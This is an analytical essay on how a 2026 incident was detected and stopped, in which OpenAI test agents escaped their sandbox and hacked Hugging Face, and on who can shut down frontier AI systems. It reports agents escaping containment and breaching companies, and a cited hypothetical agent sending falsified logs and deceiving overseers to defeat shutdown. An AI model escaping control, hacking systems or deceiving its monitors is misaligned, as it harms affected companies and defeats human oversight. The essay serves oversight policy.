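OpenAI would have shortened the 54 days by less than half a percent if it had acted instantly on the July 19 alert. Acting on the June 27 alert would have saved three weeks and probably prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face.

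### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI describes its main reform as "centralizing and strengthening" its incident response. It is adding a protocol for AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. The protocol will specify the kinds of behavior that staff must escalate, the teams that must take part, and who decides whether to pause a system, isolate it, warn affected companies or restart it.

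OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when automated monitors find something worrying in the models' written reasoning or actions. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

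If these deadlines had applied to the July 19 alert, the pause would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but a company that already knows what went wrong can easily overestimate how well its monitoring would have worked.

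This is only partly centralization. The common protocol should help a warning from one team reach another, which failed to happen in early July. But the deadlines mainly give authority in advance to whoever receives the page, which does not require a central office. For the most serious alerts, a test now stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false, whereas on June 27 the test continued by default until someone decided to stop it.

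The likely downside is more false halts, especially in tests that are meant to involve hacking. Caution after the incident was already slowing OpenAI down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late August the company was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

### The official response in the United States

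No public account credits a government with helping to detect or stop the agents. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by July 16. At that point, only OpenAI could have switched off the source, but no one there knew what the source was. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation.

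Congress began by requesting a briefing. The Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee made the request in a July 31 letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity as it happened. Some lawmakers also proposed new shutdown powers.

California already had a law that requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. At a hearing on August 10, an official from that office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as injury, death or enormous financial damage. The fourth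 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the incident might meet some of these conditions but doubt it meets all of them. They also object that officials often need a report to know whether the conditions apply. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* similarly warns that policymakers know only what companies choose to tell them.

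A duty to report would not have helped contain this incident. If the 15-day reporting period had started when OpenAI recognized its role on July 20, the deadline would have been August 4, three weeks after the agents' last action at Hugging Face and two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The stronger reasons for mandatory reporting are that it could help prevent the next incident and would require disclosure from companies that might prefer to stay silent. OpenAI later asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

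### The European Commission's slower inquiry

The European Union has a more centralized arrangement for advanced AI. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the AI Act's rules against developers of general-purpose models across the bloc. But the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* dates the start of this power to August 2, which was 20 days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face.

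The Commission heard about the incident early. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official who said on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission privately before their incidents became public. OpenAI can have done so only a day or so before, since it learned of its own role on July 20. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was still in talks with both companies at the end of the month.

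Formal steps came more slowly. In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report.

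In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was reportedly preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January, nearly five months after the intrusion at the earliest (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales.

The Commission may lack the legal power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Incident reporting rules may have the same gap, since a duty that covers only models on the market would miss an experimental model that is never released. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures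 of risk assessment. The exemption also seems to fit the experimental model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

These months of delay show that concentrating legal authority in one office does not by itself give that office early knowledge or a quick way to intervene. Comparing them directly with Hugging Face's 58 hours would be unfair, because investigators have to gather evidence and give companies a chance to reply, and the attack was over by August.

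### Two readings of the case

For supporters of pluralist checks, the main lesson is that an outsider responded first. Hugging Face, which did not need anyone's permission, cut the agents off six days before OpenAI's decisive alert and disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI knew its own role. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's (2026) announcement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue's company makes its money from openly shared AI, but the timeline supports his remark.

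However, Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents kept running for another six days and turned to OpenAI's internal network. Hugging Face's disclosure did not prompt the shutdown. OpenAI began stopping the test after an alert from its own monitoring, before it connected the test to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Victims can also raise the alarm only after some harm has happened, and many are less capable than Hugging Face. The agents used accounts on four other services during the incident, and OpenAI later had to notify service owners itself.

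Supporters of central authority can point out that only OpenAI could stop the intrusion at its source. Once its responders decided to act, they did not have to negotiate with anyone. If the agents had been copying themselves across the internet, a single body with that kind of control would have been very valuable.

But OpenAI had this control all along. It could have stopped the test in May, in June and on July 5, and each time it had at least part of the warning. This counts against the claim that central authorities respond faster. In early July, OpenAI's research and security staff each held different parts of the information, so a defender of the claim could argue that the company was centralized only on paper. But on June 27 responders had most of the information, and the test still went on. Sharing information better would have helped more than giving a decision maker more power.

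The case also involves a company's authority over its own operations, which is simpler than a government's authority over a company. OpenAI owned the machines, employed the responders and could stop the test without a legal order. A government agency would probably have needed inspectors inside OpenAI even to see the June 27 alert, and those inspectors might have deferred to the staff who knew the test instead of insisting on a pause.

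A government could have ordered every other developer to check its own tests immediately, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could do. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

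## Who can stop a frontier AI system, and how fast

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they were running on its own machines. A government, a court or a power company that wanted to stop them would have had to work through somebody else, and how fast it could do so would have depended largely on whether that party was willing to cooperate.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a sequence of steps, from the most precise to the most disruptive. Each step can fail in its own way.

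1. The developer, or the business using its model, notices what the system is doing. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider cuts network access and cancels credentials. This fails if the system holds credentials that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are already running on machines it does not control.
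4. The data-center operator shuts down the facility. This fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. Network companies disconnect the facility under compulsion. This fails if they miss a single path.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. This fails if the site has backup power or the system can use computers abroad.

OpenAI failed at the first step for weeks, then reached the third less than six hours after its decisive alert. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might deliberately cause several failures by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or feeding them false monitoring data. Six possible ways to stop a system therefore offer less protection than six independent safeguards would.

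### Developers and cloud providers

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, one that customers reach over the internet, without physically disconnecting any equipment. It needs no legal authority beyond its own contracts. But it first has to find out that something is wrong, which often takes longer than the withdrawal.

In one ordinary case, OpenAI took about four days to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, 2025, watched the complaints over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. Roughly three of the four days had passed by then, and the restoration took about another day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Before the release,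 some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favorable test results.

A developer can move faster when the government orders it to. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a federal export control directive barring foreign nationals from two of its newest models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for everyone. A copy of its suspension notice in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) is timestamped 12:50 a.m. UTC on June 13, three hours and 29 minutes after the directive arrived.

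Other companies had to act too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Notion, which offered Fable 5 to customers in its software, also switched it off that night. Each company passed the instruction on without a court order.

The three and a half hours cover only execution, after officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers on how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and had decided to act. Recovery took far longer. The government lifted the controls later in June, but Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that Notion did not close its own incident until July 1, almost 19 days after it began.

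A cloud provider could also act alone by suspending a customer's account or stopping the machines the customer rents. Its contracts usually allow this when a customer breaks the rules. But the provider mainly sees accounts, machines and traffic, so it may not be able to tell an AI agent that is attacking hospitals from one that is testing software.

### Data centers, networks and electricity

The operator of a data center can cut power to one rack of computers or to the whole building. IFP notes that a data center can cut its power use by gigawatts in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminum smelter has to wind down slowly. But many operators only rent space and power to companies that own the computers. Such an operator might fear a lawsuit if it cut off a tenant on a stranger's warning. A court order would settle the matter, but getting one takes time.

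Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical agent. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending its owner falsified logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its machines, and nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials, so the second and third steps of the ladder have both failed.

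Cutting the facility off from the internet would mean contacting every company that carries its traffic. Those companies would have to know every path in and out before they started, and the system would stay connected until the last of them acted. Colgan and colleagues call the existing legal powers ill-suited, untested or both.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI agent's electricity fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that power grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

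Even a lawful power cut might achieve little, because data centers have backup generators. In two recent events described by Colgan and colleagues, on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A government would also have to stop the generators, which probably means sending people to the site or persuading the operator.

Disconnecting a huge customer without notice could also cause harm, so a utility has good reason to hesitate. In *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, Behr (2026) reported that the body overseeing the reliability of North America's grid had warned of cascading outages if the largest data centers remained unregulated. In March 2026 that body was still drafting standards for them.

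The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them for purposes other than stopping AI systems. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility not to retire a power plant. Since May 2026, according to Spotlight PA (2026), the department has issued six emergency authorizations that let two grid operators make data centers run on their own generators when electricity is scarce. The operators said they had not yet needed this authority. Using it would take a data center off the grid but leave its computers running.

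The Brown finding applies to a narrower range of dangers than its headline suggests, because Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines. In a civilizational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and cutting the power would probably fail if a system could copy itself faster than they could issue orders. Between these extremes, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts when private firms refuse to act.

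### State, federal and European governments

State officials cannot directly shut down a hosted model. They can use permits, utility regulation and the courts, and *The President and the Power Grid* notes that Congress left states substantial authority over power plants. These tools are better suited to preventing construction than to stopping a running system. In August 2026, a Massachusetts judge paused part of a data center's expansion, but the order covered four backup generators that the company had not yet installed (CLF, *Court Orders Markley to Pause Lowell Data Center Expansion*, 2026).

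Courts may also receive conflicting requests. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution* describes a suit to stop the AI company xAI from running unpermitted gas turbines. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. The case concerns pollution, not a dangerous AI system, but it shows that a powerful federal government may use its influence to keep a facility running.

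The June directive is the best evidence that the federal executive can already halt a hosted model quickly. But it restricted who could use the models, and on its face did not require Anthropic to stop an agent running by itself. It worked because Anthropic complied. If a company refused, officials would have to ask a court to enforce the order or find someone else who controlled the machines.

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The developer or its suppliers would still have to switch the model off. The Commission's handling of the July intrusion suggests its normal procedure takes months, although it might act faster in a serious emergency.

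The ranking below is for a hosted model under current law. The lower places are debatable because hardly anyone has tried.

| Actor | What it can switch off | Legal power | What it must know first | Best evidence on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer | Its own copies of the model | Control of its service | That the model is misbehaving | 3.5 hours after an order; about a day for a careful rollback |
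| 2. Cloud provider | Accounts and rented machines | Customer contracts | Which accounts run the system | Hours, at the developer's request |
| 3. Federal government | Nothing directly | Export controls; court action | Which company and model to name | 3.5 hours when the company complied |
| 4. Data-center operator | Racks or a whole building | Contracts; a court order if it is unwilling | Which machines run the system | Seconds for the hardware; longer if a court must decide |
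| 5. Network carriers | Internet connections | Ill-suited or untested | Every path in and out | Untested |
| 6. European Commission | Nothing directly | Requests for withdrawal, backed by fines | Evidence of a breach or serious risk | Months in its first inquiry |
| 7. State government | Nothing directly | Permits, utility rules and courts | A violation of state law | No quick power over a running model |
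| 8. Utility | The grid connection | No lawful way to disconnect urgently | The site and its backup power | Too slow, and generators may keep it running |

### Training runs and released weights

A training run is easier to stop than a hosted model in most respects. No customers depend on it, and developers regularly save copies of the model during training, so a mistaken halt wastes time and money but loses little finished work. However, if an order only stopped the machines, the developer could resume training from the latest copy, or a thief could steal it.

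An outsider may find it harder to stop a whole training run now that large companies spread training over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 as an example. One company still coordinates the work and can end it everywhere, but a utility or data-center operator might be able to stop only part of it. Outsiders also have to learn that the run exists. The largest runs used well over 100 megawatts in 2025, which makes their sites conspicuous, but power use does not show what is happening inside them.

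Decentralized training has no such coordinator, so a mature version of it would have nobody to receive a shutdown order. Volunteers or small companies contribute machines over the internet, and if one fails, the others can reorganize and continue. Kryś and colleagues found that this method had produced models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), far behind the leading systems, and that no project was yet fully decentralized.

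Once a developer releases a model's weights, the file of parameters needed to run it, the developer drops from first place in the ranking to near the bottom because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Kryś and colleagues note, however, that running a powerful model at scale still takes specialized computers, most of which are in large data centers. Cloud providers and data-center operators then become the best placed to act. But they would have to find every copy, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous.

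A single order binding every host would again be faster than negotiating with each one separately, but it would apply only to companies in the government's jurisdiction and would not help officials find the other copies.

### Matching an order to the right switch

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes shutdown mechanisms at every level from chips to network addresses. Each mechanism has an owner who can operate it, and that owner may not be the developer. Before issuing an order, an official has to know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to check that it worked.

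"Shut it down" is often an inadequate instruction because the action needed depends on the case. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several companies to act together. In the second case, an authority with a contact list and a few engineers could well respond faster than one that has sweeping powers but lacks those resources.

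The June directive was poorly matched to its apparent purpose. The government was worried about one technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards, but it restricted access by nationality. As a result, every customer lost both models. Anthropic says the weaknesses exposed in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the directive was a false halt affecting a product with hundreds of millions of users.

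### The shutdown proposals

Most of the proposed laws focus on who may order an AI system stopped. The most developed, a U.S. House bill called the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems. It would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

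The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended behavior that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or concealment of the system's actions from a monitor. It could also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so.

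A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing.

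The bill would probably not have covered the central events of July 2026. Its list of incidents excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but the bill doesn't define the broader phrase "structured testing" that way. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the same gap and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released its experimental model. The circulated draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced its role, which may explain the poor fit.

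The bill would not reach the hypothetical hacking agent in the Brown paper either. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and a mid-sized firm would fall well below that. Its emergency power also does not extend to data centers, network carriers or utilities as such. The bill would help when a large developer could stop a system but refused. That case is important, but the federal government already has some influence there.

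The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, though Lieu hoped Congress would pass it before the end of the year. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act is broader. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting, but on November 19 one of its sponsors published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

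Two other proposals were pending in early December, according to the newsletter Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of these proposals is law. Evaluators inside a company could speed up detection, but a shutdown power alone would not.

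California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on September 18, 2026, to strengthen independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Recommendations followed in November. An executive order can direct state agencies, but California does not yet have the legal power to shut down private companies' models and would almost certainly need legislation to get it.

### Triggers that need no fresh decision

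Industrial plants avoid much of this delay by deciding in advance when to shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues cite the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. In a typical design, sensors measure something like pressure, and a separate controller closes valves if the reading exceeds a fixed limit, without waiting for a manager's approval. Many plants use three sensors and act when any two agree, so one broken sensor can't cause a false halt or prevent a real one.

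Stock exchanges apply the same idea to panic selling. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, and each time it resumed automatically.

A badly chosen trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed, and regulators suspended the scheme within the week.

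AI has no equivalent of a share index, but some events are clear enough to serve as triggers. A test could stop automatically if an agent reached the open internet from a supposedly isolated environment or used a credential that nobody had given it. OpenAI has moved in this direction since July, with a plan to end tests when nobody answers an alert. The agents' first internet access in May would have set off this kind of trigger if the monitoring had recognized it.

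Automatic shutdowns suit training and testing better than widely used products. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some researchers' time, but stopping a model that hospitals rely on could endanger people. For widely used products, an automatic response might instead slow the system, remove one capability or switch to an earlier version. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct officials to consider graduated measures like these.

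### Fast powers in the wrong hands

A shutdown power that works within hours can also do damage that quickly. Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch under the AI Kill Switch Act. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and threatens free expression. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off or when it would be justified.

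The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 gives some idea of how fast a government can act. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop these limits. On the 27th, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can also cut a firm off from military contractors.

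Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions and found that they were probably illegal retaliation. The executive had carried out its threat in three days, while the court ruled 27 days after the announcement and 17 days after the suit. The protection was incomplete, because on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

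Seventeen days is quick for litigation, but it is long enough for customers to leave, and the threat of going through the same thing could make other companies more obedient. This dispute was over contract terms, not the shutdown of a dangerous system. Still, a company that has been through it may doubt the government's motives when a later emergency order arrives. Anthropic received such an order in June, though the two actions may have been unrelated. If companies cannot tell safety orders from political ones, some will contest orders they should obey at once.

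Supporters of emergency powers can answer that narrow triggers and later review would limit the danger without slowing the first response. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent legal process, although it says the June directive did not follow one. Only some of the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act are narrow. Its thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million are fairly clear, but the trigger for a system pursuing an unintended goal could cover many ordinary faults, and an official looking for a pretext might have tried to apply it to GPT-4o's flattery.

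Its review procedure is also weaker than it needs to be. The secretary who issued the order would be the first to reconsider it, and a company might wait weeks for a court while its product remained offline. A legislature could instead make every emergency order expire after, say, five days unless a judge extended it. The government could still act quickly, but officials, not the company, would have to go to court if they wanted the shutdown to continue. The judge might sometimes let a dangerous system restart because the evidence was secret or hard to understand. Requiring officials to give their reasons at the start would reduce that risk. The June letter did not give reasons in any detail.

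## Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike outage

Nobody can order every owner of a vulnerable computer to repair it. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, its maintainers write and publish a correction, called a *patch*. Companies that build the software into their own products then release new versions, and the operators of the affected machines install them. Each operator can act without permission but can protect only its own machines, so the hazard lasts until the slowest operator acts. Two severe flaws, Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021, show how long that can take, while the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 shows what can go wrong when a single company can change millions of machines at once.

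### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt their connections. An attacker could send a server a short test message, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory in reply, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

Heartbleed had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when two groups found it independently. Neel Mehta of Google discovered it on March 21, 2014, and Google began patching its own servers the same day, but it did not tell OpenSSL's developers until April 1. The security firm Codenomicon found the flaw on April 2 and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity center. OpenSSL's developers published a patch on April 7, after learning of the second discovery. That was 17 days after Mehta found the flaw and six days after Google told them about it.

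*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. Twenty-two hours after the announcement, only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable. Within 48 hours, no site in the top 500 was. The response was barely quick enough, because the first attack on the networks the researchers monitored came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. They found no sign of earlier attacks, from before the announcement.

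Smaller operators also moved quickly for a few days. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports that four daily scans of the whole internet found 1.76 million vulnerable web servers on April 10 and 1.47 million by Sunday, April 13.

Patching nearly stopped after about two weeks. The vulnerable share of encrypted sites in the top million had at least halved in the first two days, to 11.5%. Eight weeks later it was 3.1%, an average halving time of about a month. Unlike the five bodies in the simple model, real operators seem to become less likely to act as time passes, and those who have not patched after two weeks may well never do so.

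Two days after the announcement, ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable servers, and nine of the ten belonged to hosting companies or cloud providers. When a few of these companies patched many machines at once in late April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. A coordinator could therefore have achieved a lot by contacting ten companies, although some rented machines to customers and could not patch those themselves.

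Patching also stopped only further leaks, and attackers might already have copied a site's encryption keys. To be safe, a site had to create a new key, replace its certificate (the file that proves its identity to visitors) and cancel the old one. Nearly three-quarters of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days patched within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those, 14% reused the old key, so the replacement gained them nothing. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), which also covers sites that patched promptly, reports slightly better results, but owners still had not replaced 73% of vulnerable certificates three weeks after the announcement. Cancellations also dropped sharply at weekends.

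### An email to the stragglers

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric's team tested whether writing to the remaining operators would help. They excluded devices such as printers and firewalls, many of which had no patch. They randomly divided the contacts for the other networks into two groups and emailed one on April 28 and the other on May 7. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to advice on fixing them.

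Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine on their list, compared with 26.8% of the second group, which had not yet heard from the researchers. The second group caught up once it received emails too, and within a couple of weeks about 57% of each group had started patching.

The recipients probably already knew about Heartbleed. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey did, and all had taken some action before the email arrived. Their most common explanations were that their own checks had missed the listed machines or that they did not directly control them. Seventeen volunteers are a small and probably conscientious sample, but their answers suggest that many operators needed a list of machines more than an order, which Durumeric and colleagues had no legal power to give. However, more than 40% of the contacts still had not patched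 a single listed machine, and an authority able to fine them might have done better.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to record events, such as failed logins. Because of the Log4Shell flaw, Log4j could fetch code from an attacker's server and run it if the text it recorded contained a specially written instruction. An attacker might therefore be able to take over a machine by typing that instruction into a login form.

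Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, often several layers deep, and its volunteer maintainers had no list of users. As a result, many organizations could not tell whether they were running it. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US panel of officials and industry experts called the Cyber Safety Review Board, reconstructed the following events. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

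| Date (2021) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24 | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j |
| November 29 | Apache's volunteers begin reviewing a fix on a public website |
| December 1–2 | A technology company records the earliest known use of the flaw, apparently someone testing the engineer's demonstration |
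| December 6 | Apache posts a trial version of the fix |
| December 9 | A Chinese security company discusses the flaw on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| December 10 | Apache releases the fix, and CISA issues a warning |
| December 13 | CISA opens a public list of affected products |
| December 17 | CISA issues an emergency directive giving civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw |

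Apache took 16 days to release the fix, but released it only about a day after learning that the flaw was no longer secret. Apache works in the open, which may have revealed the flaw. The Board thought the Chinese company might have found it by studying the trial version, but could not confirm this.

Attackers needed even less time. One technology company saw a surge in scans for vulnerable machines within two hours of publication. Five days after the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was recording 400 attempted attacks per second. Researchers also found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three further versions by the end of December, so operators who had patched at once had to patch again.

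CISA's emergency directive came a week after the fix and bound only civilian federal agencies, but a standing rule had already required federal agencies to fix the flaw. In November, CISA had created a catalog of flaws that attackers were known to be using and ordered federal agencies to fix anything on it. It added Log4Shell to the catalog on December 10, the day Apache released the fix and within a day of the disclosure.

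According to the Board, the organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff ready to act. Few organizations could move as fast as the incident required. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Some software suppliers publish lists of the components in their products, which should have made the search easier, but none of the groups the Board interviewed about these lists had used them to find Log4j.

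By July 2022, the Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts expected. These findings partly reflected missing evidence, since most victims had no duty to report an attack and nobody kept a central record. The Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

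### China's two-day rule

China has a more centralized system for reporting flaws. Under regulations issued in July 2021, a company that finds a flaw in its own network products must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Alibaba sold products that contained Log4j, so the rule arguably required a report by November 26. The ministry says Alibaba called on December 13, 17 days after that date.

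Later that month, Chinese and Western media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership because of the delay. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not verify the reason. When it asked, a Chinese diplomat passed on a statement in which the ministry called Alibaba's discovery "worthy of recognition" and did not mention a penalty.

If Alibaba had met the deadline, the ministry would have known about Log4Shell almost two weeks before the public. It could have advised important Chinese operators to disable the vulnerable feature, which might have protected some of them. But each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely, and only Apache could have released an official fix. When the ministry did learn of the flaw, it took four days to publish a warning, which appeared on December 17, a week after CISA's first one.

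The Board worried mainly that early reports would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before anyone could patch them. The United States government also uses undisclosed flaws for spying. The Chinese rule does not appear to stop a researcher from telling the software's maintainers, but a company that has seen Alibaba punished may hesitate to report to a foreign foundation first. The regulations also forbid public disclosure during "major national events" without the consent of the Ministry of Public Security, so one ministry could delay a warning to everyone else.

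### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out an update that made Falcon look for a 21st item of data in a list of 20, and the error crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. Airlines were still recovering the next day, GeekWire reported in *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*.

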